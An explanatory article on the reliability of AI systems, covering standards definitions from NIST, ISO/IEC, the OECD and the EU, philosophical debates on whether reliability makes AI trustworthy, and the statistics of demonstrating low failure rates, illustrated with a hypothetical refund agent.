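# Reliability of AI systems: consistent performance under expected conditions as part of trustworthiness

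## What it means for an AI system to be reliable

Reliability is a system's ability to do its job consistently, without failing, under the conditions it is meant for. Engineers have long measured it in machines and software, and governments and standards bodies now count it among the properties that make an AI system trustworthy. For example, an online shop might use an AI customer-service agent to decide on refunds. A customer asks for her money back on a faulty kettle, and the shop's policy plainly entitles her to it. If the shop's engineers give the agent this request five times, with the same wording, order record and policy, and it approves the refund three times and refuses it twice, the agent is unreliable.

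The three approvals show that the agent can decide the case correctly, but they offer little reassurance to the customer, who gets only one attempt, or run. They should not reassure the shop either, because if the engineers had tried the request just once, they would have had a good chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Much of this variation comes from how a language model, the program at the agent's core, produces text. The model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Suppose the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.6 and "refuse" 0.4 when it reaches the decision. Over five runs, the most likely number of approvals is three, which occurs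 about 35 percent of the time. Early draws also affect later ones, because the model computes each new set of probabilities from text that includes them. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which in principle removes the randomness.

An agent is a language model that software connects to tools and runs in a loop. The model reads the request and writes a command, such as one to look up the order. The software runs the command and adds the result to the text, which the model uses to choose its next step, until it issues the refund or closes the case. A mistake in the lookup therefore carries over into the decision. ISO/IEC's *Information Technology* (2024), an outline for a planned international standard, describes a similar agent that schedules client meetings using prompts,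 calls to a language model that draws on the user's email, and access to a calendar. Sometimes it fails to identify the right participants or calendar entries and proposes overlapping meetings, which the outline classes as a reliability failure.

### A definition with three blanks

The definition that most American discussion starts from appears in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary risk-management framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST took the wording from a technical specification numbered ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022. Reliability, on this account, is an item's ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The specification itself, ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), defines trustworthiness as meeting stakeholders' expectations in a way that someone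 can verify, and lists reliability as one characteristic among many, beside accuracy, robustness, safety and others. NIST gives it a more basic place. In its scheme "valid and reliable" is a necessary condition of trustworthiness and the base on which the other characteristics rest. (Philosophers would add that trusting a thing may involve more than relying on it.)

Nobody can apply this definition to the refund agent until someone decides what performance the shop requires, under which conditions, and for how long.

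The required performance is the part of the definition that people most often leave unspecified. The shop's agent succeeded all five times if it only had to answer each request in the proper form without crashing, but it failed twice if it had to make the decision that the shop's policy dictates. Older software engineering tends to use the first standard. *ISO 25010*, a model of software quality, divides reliability into four parts that mostly concern whether a program keeps running: freedom from faults in normal operation, availability when users need the system, the ability to keep working despite faults, and recovery after an interruption.

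The ISO/IEC outline is inconsistent about whether reliability includes correctness. It says that a reliability assessment does not determine whether an AI system's output is factually correct, yet it counts the scheduling agent's "otherwise incorrect" meetings as reliability failures. NIST more clearly treats reliability as a goal for the overall correctness of a system's operation in expected use. NIST's reading is surely more useful for systems whose whole product is an answer or a decision, since an agent that never crashes but rejects valid claims has not done its job.

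Even then, the shop must decide how many wrong decisions of each kind it will accept, because a wrongful refusal harms a customer and a wrongful approval costs the shop the price of a kettle. NIST's framework leaves these thresholds to human judgment, and its companion playbook, *Measure*, tells organisations to define their own acceptable limits for system performance.

Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary with nearly the same definition, lists the mode of operation, stress levels, the environment and maintenance among these conditions. Each item applies naturally to a pump or a turbine and has a counterpart in the refund agent. Stress might be the number of requests arriving at once. The environment includes the languages customers write in and the state of the order database. It also matters how often each kind of request occurs in real use, which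 engineers call the operational profile. An agent that fails only on gifts returned without a receipt will look less reliable in January, when people return holiday gifts, than in October.

Maintenance is awkward for AI systems when a company rents access to a language model, because the outside provider may change the model. In a case described in the ISO/IEC outline, the provider updated the model at irregular intervals without its users' knowledge. Newer versions performed better in the company's field, but some updates stopped the model from producing output in the form that the rest of the system needed, and the company had to rewrite its prompts. The outline treats this as a matter of quality or adaptability for the model, but it is a reliability failure for the system built on it. If a shop tests its agent in spring and records the model only as "current model" in the test conditions,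 the result gives little indication of how the agent will perform in autumn.

The time interval is the last part to specify. Under Electropedia's definition, it can be measured in calendar time, operating cycles or distance travelled, whichever suits the item, but the units should always be clear. For the refund agent, the natural unit is probably the request. Another case in the ISO/IEC outline involves a program that applied business rules inside a banking product. It had been tested extensively, but nobody had measured its reliability. Engineers later set a target of an 85 percent probability of running for 24 hours without failure. Their modelling indicated 45 further potential failures, which they then found and fixed. The length of the interval makes a large difference to such a target. If a program just meets it and each day is independent of the last, the chance of running without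 failure is about 32 percent for a week and under 1 percent for 30 days.

The outline has since become a formal project. ISO/IEC's *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2026) is meant to set out metrics and a statistical procedure for assessing AI systems, but it was still a working draft in late May 2026.

### Other official wordings

The same standards bodies define reliability differently in ISO/IEC 22989, their 2022 standard on AI terminology, where it is the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) carried that standard over unchanged into European standards. The wording was used earlier in information security. Electropedia's *reliability* (2020), an entry for the Internet of Things, credits the same words to ISO/IEC 27000:2018, an information security vocabulary. The trustworthiness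 vocabulary from which NIST borrowed has two entries for reliability, and ISO/IEC explains that it kept several definitions of some characteristics to serve different domains.

This shorter wording drops two of the blanks, the interval and the conditions. It also replaces what someone requires with what someone intends, which may be different. Suppose the shop's policy gives customers 30 days to return a kettle, but the developers misread it and build in a limit of 14. The agent then refuses every request made on day 20, just as its developers intended. This is consistent intended behaviour, but it violates the policy every time. *Reliability*, an entry in a handbook on trustworthy AI, ties the property even more closely to the developers by saying that the system should behave exactly as they "intended and anticipated". The entry then gives what it calls the usual definition, the probability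 that a system performs its intended functions under expected conditions, which can at least be estimated.

*Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), states that AI systems should function appropriately in "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions" throughout their lifecycle. It does not define reliability, and "appropriately" leaves the required level of performance open. But it covers a much broader range of conditions than a developer might choose. Customers who invent a clause of the refund policy, or paste in an official-looking instruction to approve the claim, are examples of foreseeable misuse, so under the OECD principle the shop cannot dismiss those cases as something the agent was never meant to handle.

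The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, distinguish reliability from reproducibility but cover both under one heading. A reliable system works as it should across many inputs and situations, and a reproducible one behaves the same way when someone repeats an experiment under the same conditions. By these definitions, the five refund requests primarily reveal a failure of reproducibility, since the input did not change. The group's definition of reliability is close to what ISO/IEC calls robustness. The later EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

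So the same test result can have different names in Geneva, Paris and Brussels. The differences matter because each wording calls for a different test: counting failures over a stated period, comparing behaviour with a design, trying out misuse, or repeating a single input. NIST compared its own framework with ISO/IEC guidance on AI applications and found that the guidance includes predictability and dependability, which have no separate counterparts among NIST's seven characteristics.

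NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a notice that a revised version is in progress. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The definition of reliability refers to none of these, so its wording may well survive the revision. In April 2026, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the agency also released a concept note for a companion profile on critical infrastructure. US agencies have also begun to write "super intelligence" for what they used to call artificial intelligence, and a footnote in a supervisory framework from the bank regulator OCC (2026) traces the usage to an executive order.

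### Neighbouring properties

People often use several other terms for good performance as if they meant reliability. In each case below, a system has either reliability or one of these other properties, but not both.

| Property | Meaning | A case that separates it from reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of tasks a system gets right on average | The agent decides 99 percent of 1,000 daily requests correctly. It is accurate, but it cannot get through a day without failure. |
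| Validity | Fitness for a specific intended use, backed by evidence | The agent applies last year's refund policy without a slip. It is reliable against its written specification and invalid for this year's customers. |
| Robustness | Keeping up performance when conditions depart from the expected ones | The agent handles every English request correctly and breaks down in Portuguese, which the shop does not serve. It is reliable and not robust. |
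| Determinism | Producing exactly the same output whenever the input is the same | The agent approves the kettle refund five times in five different wordings. It is reliable and not deterministic. |
| Consistency | Giving the same outcome, right or wrong, when the same task comes again under the same conditions | The agent refuses the valid claim all five times. It is consistent and unreliable. |

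Accuracy causes the most confusion, because the same average can describe very different behaviour. Two agents might each approve 60 percent of valid claims. One gives every claim a 60 percent chance, as in the kettle example. The other always approves claims with a receipt attached, which make up 60 percent of the total, and always refuses the rest. A shop can use the second agent for claims with receipts, where it never fails, and send the others to a member of staff. It can't do the same with the first agent, because it can't predict from a request whether the agent will approve it. NIST asks that accuracy figures come with realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, and suggests breaking results down by segments of the data. Such a breakdown would reveal the second agent's dependence on receipts, but detecting the first agent's inconsistency requires sending the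 same request more than once.

Making a system deterministic stops it from contradicting itself when given the same input, but can make it wrong more often on some inputs. In the earlier example, the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.6, so if the software always takes the likeliest token, the customer with the kettle gets her refund every time. For another valid claim, the model may give "approve" a probability of only 0.4. That customer would get a refund in about two runs out of five with sampling, but never without it. Removing chance therefore makes the agent more consistent in both cases but more often right only in the first.

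A reliable system usually produces consistent outcomes, but not always. If a shop's policy allows either a refund or a replacement for a faulty kettle, an agent that sometimes offers one and sometimes the other is still following the policy. Two customers with the same complaint might nevertheless feel that they deserved the same remedy, which would give the shop a reason to add consistency to the agent's requirements.

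Robustness is harder to distinguish from reliability, because the border between them depends on which conditions someone has specified as expected. *Reliability for AI in UK Defence*, a guide to the Ministry of Defence's AI principles, uses reliability for performance within "defined operational parameters" and robustness for performance on inputs and scenarios outside the intended design. Yet it also says a reliable military system should perform in extreme or adverse environments, since armed forces plan for those. The border could also move for the refund agent without any change to the agent itself. If the shop opens a branch in Brazil, Portuguese becomes an expected condition, and a failure in Portuguese that used to count against robustness now counts against reliability.

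A seller can make a system more reliable on paper by vouching for it under fewer conditions. NIST's account of robustness partly guards against this because it also requires a system to keep potential harm to people low in unexpected settings. For example, an agent that cannot read Portuguese could pass a request in Portuguese to a human colleague instead of refusing it.

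## Arguments about whether reliability makes a system trustworthy

NIST treats reliability as part of the basis for trustworthiness. But few people would say that a lift that never breaks down deserves their trust in the way a friend does. Philosophers debate two questions about how reliability relates to trust. Moral philosophers ask whether a machine can deserve trust at all. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, ask whether a good track record entitles people to believe a system's output when nobody can follow how the system reached it.

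### Reliance plus something more

Most philosophers who write about trust think it is reliance plus some further element. Their main evidence is how people react to being let down. A driver whose car won't start is annoyed, but it would be odd for her to want an apology from the car. If a friend gives away her secret, she feels betrayed, and the friend owes her an apology. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, find the same difference in a patient's view of a physician. The patient relies on the physician's training for a correct diagnosis, and also expects the physician to act in the patient's interest.

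Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person being trusted, and one can exist without the other. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without a medical qualification before a court found her guilty of fraud. Her patients very probably trusted her, but she was not trustworthy. Similarly, customers may like a refund agent that does not deserve their trust.

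Philosophers disagree about what trustworthiness requires beyond reliability. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that it requires goodwill towards the person who trusts. Karen Jones added in 1996 that the trusted person should be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. In 2014, Katherine Hawley proposed commitment instead. On her view, trustworthy people avoid commitments they can't meet and keep the ones they have, whatever their motives. Someone who buys coffee at the same shop every morning is reliable but has promised nothing, so the owner has no reason to feel betrayed when the customer stays at home.

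These answers can lead to different conclusions about the same person. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, borrows a case from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. His staff can rely on him, but he has no goodwill towards them, so Baier would not call him trustworthy. He could count as trustworthy on Hawley's account, which requires only that he keep his commitments, but predictability alone is not enough on either account.

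### Ryan's argument against trustworthy AI

Ryan uses this distinction to argue that AI can be reliable but never trustworthy. He is criticising the European Commission's expert group, which wanted the technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations around it.

He begins with five conditions that usually hold when one person trusts another to do something. The person who trusts is confident that the other will do it, believes the other is competent, is vulnerable if the other fails, may feel betrayed by a failure, and expects the other to act from a particular kind of motive.

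Software can meet the first three conditions. The customer with the faulty kettle may be confident that the shop's agent will approve her refund, the agent may be competent to decide the case, and she loses the price of the kettle if it decides wrongly.

The idea of betrayal is harder to apply to machines. The philosopher Herman Tavani imagined his robot chauffeur refusing to drive through a red light when his wife urgently needed to get to a hospital. He wrote that he would feel let down, but that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betraying him because its programming left it no other choice. Ryan agrees and concludes that machines can disappoint people but not betray them.

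Ryan argues that software cannot be motivated by goodwill, because it has no feelings and so cannot care about the customer. He thinks it cannot be motivated by a sense of obligation either, because that would require that people could sensibly blame it for failing, and the blame belongs to those who build, sell and use the software.

The remaining account of trust, the rational account, treats trust as a prediction from past behaviour and ignores motives. AI easily meets this standard. So does the employer in Potter's example, whose staff can predict his conduct without trusting him. Ryan therefore treats the rational account as a theory of reliance rather than trust. AI meets every condition for reliance but fails two of the conditions for trust.

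Ryan does not object to trusting the people behind a system. For example, someone who buys a lamp on eBay relies on the website to process the payment and trusts the company to deal fairly. He worries that calling the software itself trustworthy lets a company blame the software when things go wrong, and he would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the condition about motives. Critics of Jones's similar definition accuse it of circularity. They point out that people who can do something may still not bother, so a definition of trustworthy people needs a clause requiring that they will use their competence. Software doesn't hold back out of laziness or spite, so it doesn't need this clause. Without it, trustworthiness amounts to reliable competence, which a machine can have. People already talk this way about the postal service, which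 follows its rules whether or not anyone is counting on it. This is a fair reply to Jones, but it does not explain what Potter's employer lacks, who is also reliably competent.

Ryan also limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. Language models that can both draft contracts and debug software no longer fit that description well. His conclusion applies to them only if they too lack feelings and cannot bear blame, and their wider range of skills does not settle either question.

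Durán and Pozzi describe several philosophers who think trust in AI is possible. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues hold that a physician trusts a diagnostic system, in a simple sense, once she relies on it without continuing to check it. Philip Nickel thinks she trusts it when she gives it some of her own discretion, although the resulting obligations fall on its designers. Margit Sutrop argues that talk of trusting AI is really about trusting the people who make and use it. Nickel and Sutrop therefore agree with Ryan about who has the obligations, and much of their dispute with him is about the word "trust". Ferrario's proposal differs more from Ryan's view, but Durán and Pozzi doubt that it describes anything more than reliance; people also stop checking things they merely rely on, such as light switches.

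A system that is reliably bad is a good test of these views. Suppose the shop's managers try to save money by having the agent refuse every valid claim above $200, betting that few customers will appeal. The agent always does exactly what the managers require, so it cheats every customer who makes such a claim.

Ryan's account assigns blame well. The customers have a right to feel betrayed by the managers, and the agent is only the managers' instrument. But the label he recommends, "reliable AI", does not help the customers, because it fits the cheating agent as accurately as an honest one until someone specifies whose requirements count. Ferrario's simple trust is worse for the customers, since it would have them stop checking the agent, which is what the managers want.

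### Obligations that come from function

A rival account holds that a machine can be trustworthy without having a mind. It defines trustworthiness as a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligations and derives a machine's obligations from its function.

Artefacts can have two kinds of function. The design function is what the makers intended. The other, which philosophers call the etiological function, comes from history. Knives, for example, have the function of cutting because earlier knives cut things, which was useful to people, and that usefulness helps explain why people still make knives. The two functions usually match, but when they conflict, the account gives priority to the etiological one. Suppose the designers of a cancer-detection program, by mistake or on purpose, left it unable to recognise the most common tumours. The program would work as designed but would not be trustworthy,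 because such programs exist to find tumours.

The same program is a problem for Hawley's commitment view. Machines don't make promises, so their commitments would have to come from their design, and this program meets all of those. Her view also allows people to stay trustworthy by taking on few commitments. By that standard, a self-driving taxi that never accepted a destination would be trustworthy.

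The functional account also offers a justification for the long lists of properties in official guidelines, which usually lack one. A property belongs on the list if a system of that type needs it to do its job. A credit-scoring system should be able to explain its scores, because a rejected applicant needs to know how to improve hers. A diagnostic system may not need to explain as much to patients if they could not follow the medical details anyway. On this view, trustworthiness comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the context.

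Whether the cheating refund agent is untrustworthy on this account depends on why refund agents have spread. If they exist to settle claims properly, that historical function overrides the designers' intention that the agent refuse large claims, and the agent is untrustworthy. But if shops keep buying them because they reduce payouts, then refusing valid claims explains their continued existence, and a cheating agent would count as trustworthy. Avoiding that result requires specifying whose benefit counts. New types of system are also a problem for the account because they have no history, so only their designers' intentions can define their function.

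### Reliability that users can see

Other philosophers accept that AI can't be morally trustworthy but argue that this hardly matters. People who use a system to help them decide are vulnerable to its mistakes, so they need to follow its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. These philosophers define reliability as consistent competence, both in actual cases and in similar ones that might have arisen. They argue that reliability is enough if the system also communicates how confident it is and why.

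Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child-welfare staff decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. It gives each report a score of up to 20, based on hundreds of items of data. An investigation is mandatory if the score passes a threshold, and a human screener decides if it doesn't. Suppose a person of perfect conscience produced the scores instead. The screener could not tell from her conscience whether an 18 was correct. The screener would need to know how well she understands the warning signs of harm and how sure she is in this case, because an 18 with 80 percent confidence calls for a different response from an 18 with 20 percent confidence. The screener would also benefit from knowing that her confidence would fall sharply if a parent's recent drug charge were not on file.

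This is a strong argument about what a screener needs, but the confidence figure has to be the right kind. Defenders of the proposal mention the F1 score, a common measure that combines the share of a model's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. The F1 score is a single number for a whole test set, so it is the same for every caller and can't show which cases are doubtful. A probability for each case can, if it is well calibrated, meaning that cases marked 80 percent turn out right about 80 percent of the time.

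A system can be perfectly calibrated and still have the wrong goal. The cheating agent could say it is 99 percent sure that a claim falls under the managers' rule for refusal, and be correct. The defenders concede this, noting that someone can be a perfectly competent liar. They limit their case to systems trained on data with known right answers, but those answers may be stand-ins for what people care about. The Allegheny tool predicts future involvement with child-welfare services, which is not the same as abuse. Its scores rise with repeated reports, including those that separated parents file against each other in custody disputes. The confidence figure also goes to the screener, although the family bears much of the risk.

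### Believing an output that nobody can explain

The second debate is about justified belief rather than motives. Suppose a cancer detector marks a biopsy image as malignant. Philosophers call such systems opaque because they perform too many calculations for any person to survey. Is the doctor justified in believing the result?

One response is to make the system less opaque. A technique called LIME, for example, estimates which inputs mattered most to a particular output. If a program predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and headache supported the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it. But the explanation comes from another program, which may also be wrong. Durán and Pozzi call the resulting need for further explanations a transparency regress. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, reports that leading explanation methods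 can disagree with one another and that adversaries can fool them.

According to reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that has a high probability of producing true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't understand the process. Most people can't explain how their eyes work, but they are justified in believing that there is a table in front of them when they see one. Similarly, a doctor who always believes a detector that is right 95 percent of the time will have true beliefs 95 percent of the time. A reliabilist can call those beliefs justified even if she doesn't know how the detector works, as long as that rate holds in her own hospital.

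In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) develops the idea into computational reliabilism, which holds that someone is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system produced it. A reliable system is one whose outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. It must tend to get things right across an appropriate range of cases, so a lucky streak does not count. Because nobody can observe this tendency directly, Durán looks for indicators of reliability. Scientists similarly trust a microscope because its makers applied the laws of optics, its user knows how to handle it, and other scientists can judge what the user claims to have seen.

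His first type of indicator is technical performance, which includes error rates, data handling, tests against independent evidence and the record of similar methods. These indicators can also be evidence against trusting a system. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software faults led to overdoses, had poor testing, cryptic error messages and no backup that could stop a software failure from harming patients.

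The second type concerns how well the system draws on scientific knowledge and expert judgment, and the third concerns what happens when other people scrutinise its results. Durán illustrates both with BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers for possible drugs. It identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. Other researchers then warned that the drug might make some patients vulnerable to infections such as herpes, and the team that had used the system agreed that caution was needed with those patients. Durán regards such debate as part of what justifies the eventual belief.

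He tests the theory on a classifier that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to label faces as criminal or non-criminal. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The classifier's area under the curve was 0.954, meaning that, given one photograph from each group, it would rank the criminal's higher about 95 percent of the time. (Durán treats this as 95 percent accuracy, which is slightly different.) When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, about the same as guessing. Evidently the original classifier had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs rather than fitting noise.

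Durán nevertheless denies that anyone is justified in believing the classifier's outputs. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the classifier used no established knowledge about crime. It does well on some technical indicators but fails on the other two types of indicator.

That verdict is surely right, but it is hard to reconcile with the definition. If the classifier labeled people correctly 95 percent of the time, wherever anyone used it, it would seem to meet reliabilism's standard. The indicators appear to estimate how often a system is right and also to screen out systems that have no sound basis for being right, which is a separate requirement.

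Durán and Pozzi ask whether physicians may go on relying on a generally accurate system after it classifies a patient with cancer as healthy. They also warn of a "tyranny of the few", in which the few available indicators dominate the assessment. Grote and colleagues object that the theory assumes a field has settled standards, when AI often unsettles them. Judges, for instance, disagree about how much weight to give a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk. If nobody in a field knows what counts as good use of such a system, expert approval can't show that the system is reliable.

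In *Beyond transparency*, the preprint of the same chapter, Durán adds that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgment.

### Right answers from the wrong features

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses systems that are right for no good reason. He describes a model that detects Covid-19 from chest x-rays. The positive and negative images came from two different collections, which also differed in how much space they showed above the patient's shoulders. The model learned to use that space to classify the images. It did very well in testing and might do reasonably well in practice, even though the space has nothing to do with Covid.

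A system can have a high success rate while relying on the wrong features, or even without any skill. If 2 percent of patients have a disease, a program that declares everyone healthy is right 98 percent of the time.

Vandenburgh compares beliefs based on the x-ray model to a puzzle about knowledge. A person glances at a stopped clock that shows 8:14, and by chance it is 8:14. Her belief is true, and she has a decent reason for it because clocks are usually right, but she does not know the time. A legal example may be a closer comparison. One company runs 80 percent of the buses in a city, and an unidentified bus causes a crash. The company is probably responsible, but a court that held it liable on this evidence alone would be relying on a statistic about buses rather than evidence about the crash.

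According to Vandenburgh, both cases lack safety in a technical sense. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, meaning that it is true in all the similar situations in which the person would still hold it. At 8:15 the stopped clock would still have shown 8:14, so the belief was unsafe even when it was true. Researchers can run a comparable check on a model. When they combined healthy lungs with background features from the images of Covid patients, the x-ray model did worse on the altered images.

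A model can be safe without ignoring every irrelevant feature. Vandenburgh gives the example of a program that must report whether x is 0 or 1 but also receives an irrelevant number y, which is also 0 or 1. It computes z = x + 0.3xy and reports 1 if z is greater than 0.5. When x is 1, y can raise z from 1 to 1.3, but z is always 0 when x is 0, so the answer is never wrong. An explanation tool might well highlight y even though the output is safe. A model also doesn't have to withstand every conceivable attack to be safe. People can recognize a zebra in a place where nobody paints mules, even if they could mistake a painted mule for a zebra elsewhere.

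Vandenburgh argues that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. He takes trusting an algorithm to mean treating its output as sufficient for belief, and he holds that people should believe only what they know. On this view, reliability alone is not enough to make an algorithm trustworthy.

The principle is the weakest part of the argument. People often act sensibly on probabilities that fall short of knowledge. A doctor may order a second test because a model reports a 60 percent chance of disease, without knowing that the patient is ill. Vandenburgh's standard is better suited to cases where someone acts on the output without checking further, as the refund agent does when it closes a claim. His objection to relying on the wrong features is persuasive even for people who reject the principle, because a model that depends on an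 accidental clue can fail as soon as that clue stops matching the right answer.

### Why success in testing may not carry over

Grote and colleagues explain when a good test result justifies expecting similar performance on new cases. In the standard theory, developers draw examples at random from some distribution, which specifies how likely each kind of case is. They train a model on some of the examples and test it on the rest. If they choose the model without looking at the test cases, its accuracy on those cases is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on further cases from the same distribution.

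Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, limits how far a test score is likely to be from a system's true accuracy. With N independent test cases, the probability that the two differ by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). For 1,000 cases and a margin of five percentage points, the bound is about 1.3 percent. This guarantee applies before anyone draws the sample. The cases actually drawn may still be unrepresentative, and no one can tell from the formula whether they are.

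If developers use the test cases to choose between models, the winning model's score is no longer a reliable estimate of its performance on new cases, because part of that score may be luck. Training scores are even less reliable, because a large neural network can fit pure noise almost perfectly and then fail on everything new.

This also depends on the new cases coming from the same distribution, and in practice they often don't. Suppose the face classifier was right about 95 percent of people in each group. About 39 percent of Wu and Zhang's photographs showed people who were wanted or convicted, so about 92 percent of its "criminal" labels on such photographs would be correct. If someone then used it on a crowd of 10,000 in which 1 percent were criminals, it would correctly label 95 of the 100 criminals and wrongly label 495 of the other 9,900 people. Only about 16 percent of its "criminal"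 labels would be correct, although its overall accuracy would still be 95 percent.

Distributions change for several reasons. Background conditions may shift, as they did when new Covid variants made some early symptoms less useful for diagnosis. A system can also change the behaviour it predicts. If customers discover that the word "defective" gets refunds approved, many more requests will contain it. A model that relies on the wrong feature can fail when the data change. In a well-known case, a model told wolves from huskies partly by the snow in the background, which works only where photographers find wolves in snow. Finally, an attacker may make changes to an input that people can't see but that cause a serious error. Grote and colleagues report that engineers have no general guarantee against these changes, and that making a model robust usually takes trial and error.

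Large language models make it harder to say what counts as a new case. If a model has trained on much of the internet, its developers may be unable to tell whether a test question was in its training data. The range of possible uses also has no clear limits, so it is unclear which distribution a test should represent.

A narrower claim can sometimes avoid these difficulties. Stefan Buijsman, whose work Grote and colleagues discuss, argues that a process can justify a belief if it is reliable across a range of similar circumstances, provided the range is wide enough to rule out being right by accident. On this view, a shop whose agent is right only about claims with receipts could justifiably believe the agent's decisions on those claims, as long as new ones resemble those the shop tested.

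### Necessary, sufficient or neither

These positions answer slightly different questions, so their verdicts on reliability do not line up exactly.

| Position | Is reliability necessary? | Is it sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Baier and Hawley | Generally, for whatever someone is trusted to do | No. Trustworthiness also takes goodwill or kept commitments |
| Ryan | For sensible reliance on AI, yes | No. AI cannot become trustworthy however well it performs |
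| Function-based account | Yes | Yes, if the system reliably meets every obligation that its function creates |
| Communicated reliability | Yes, for sensible reliance | Yes, if users can also see the system's confidence and reasons. Moral trustworthiness is unnecessary |
| Durán | Yes, for justified belief | Yes, for justified belief, where the indicators support it |
| Vandenburgh | Yes | No. Users must be in a position to know that the output is correct |
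| Grote and colleagues | They do not define trustworthiness | Good test results do not even establish reliability once conditions change |

The accounts that treat reliability as sufficient for trustworthiness all require more than a high success rate. The functional account requires a system to perform its proper purpose, and Durán's indicators include scientific knowledge and outside scrutiny. Reliability is not sufficient if it means only doing what the owner wants, as the example of the cheating refund agent shows. It is much more plausible as a sufficient condition when the requirements include what customers are entitled to, but then whoever writes the requirements has to settle most of the moral questions.

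The case that trustworthiness requires reliability is stronger for machines than for people. Ryan cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who observes that people can trust someone with a mediocre record, as they do when they sign a peace treaty with a former enemy. A woman might also let her partner cut her hair for the first time, although he has no record as a barber, because she knows he cares how she will feel about the result and will be careful. An untested refund agent has no such character to make up for its missing record, so the shop must rely on evidence about the agent's performance and on what it knows about the people who built it.

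## What probability theory says about proving reliability

Suppose the shop's engineers rewrite the refund agent's instructions and send it the kettle request five more times, and it approves every refund. An agent that still refused 40 percent of the time would approve five in a row with probability 0.6^5, or about 8 percent, so the engineers can't conclude that they have fixed it. They can calculate how much a record without failures proves, and a short one proves very little.

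### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the agent fails on any one run, and assume that the runs are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chances in another. The probability of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

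p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate. It is 45 percent for five clean runs and 1 percent for 300. When n is large, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. It is inaccurate when there are few runs, giving 60 percent instead of 45 for five runs.

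If the shop handles 1,000 requests a day, an agent with 300 clean runs could still make as many as ten wrong decisions daily. The engineers would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower that limit to one a day. A single failure changes the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so an agent that failed once in 300 runs could have a true failure rate as high as 1.6 percent.

The 95 percent describes the method rather than this particular agent. Engineers who always calculate the limit this way will set it too low at most 5 percent of the time. They lose that guarantee if they keep testing until they get a result they like. For example, an agent that fails 40 percent of the time has about an 80 percent chance of passing all five tests in at least one of 20 batches.

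### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Running 3,000 tests is practical for refunds, but the same arithmetic makes testing impractical for systems that must almost never fail. Aircraft designers aim for at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight from a critical system. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993) argued that testing cannot confirm that software meets this target. For a system that runs continuously, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/t, where t is the number of hours without failure. Showing a rate of one per billion hours therefore takes three billion hours without failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 342 years. One copy that runs for a year without failing shows only that the rate is below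 about one failure per 3,000 hours.

Butler and Finelli also considered a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the majority decides. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail in the same hour about three times in ten billion hours. That would meet the target, and engineers could run enough tests to verify each version's failure rate. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 separately written versions of one program in 1986, they found that versions failed together much more often than they would if failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as many hours of testing as showing that a single program meets the target.

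Voting among several runs of one language model has a similar weakness. In the earlier example, the agent had a 40 percent chance of approving one valid claim. If the shop ran the agent five times on that claim and followed the majority, the chance of approval would fall to 32 percent, because voting makes the model's more likely answer even more likely.

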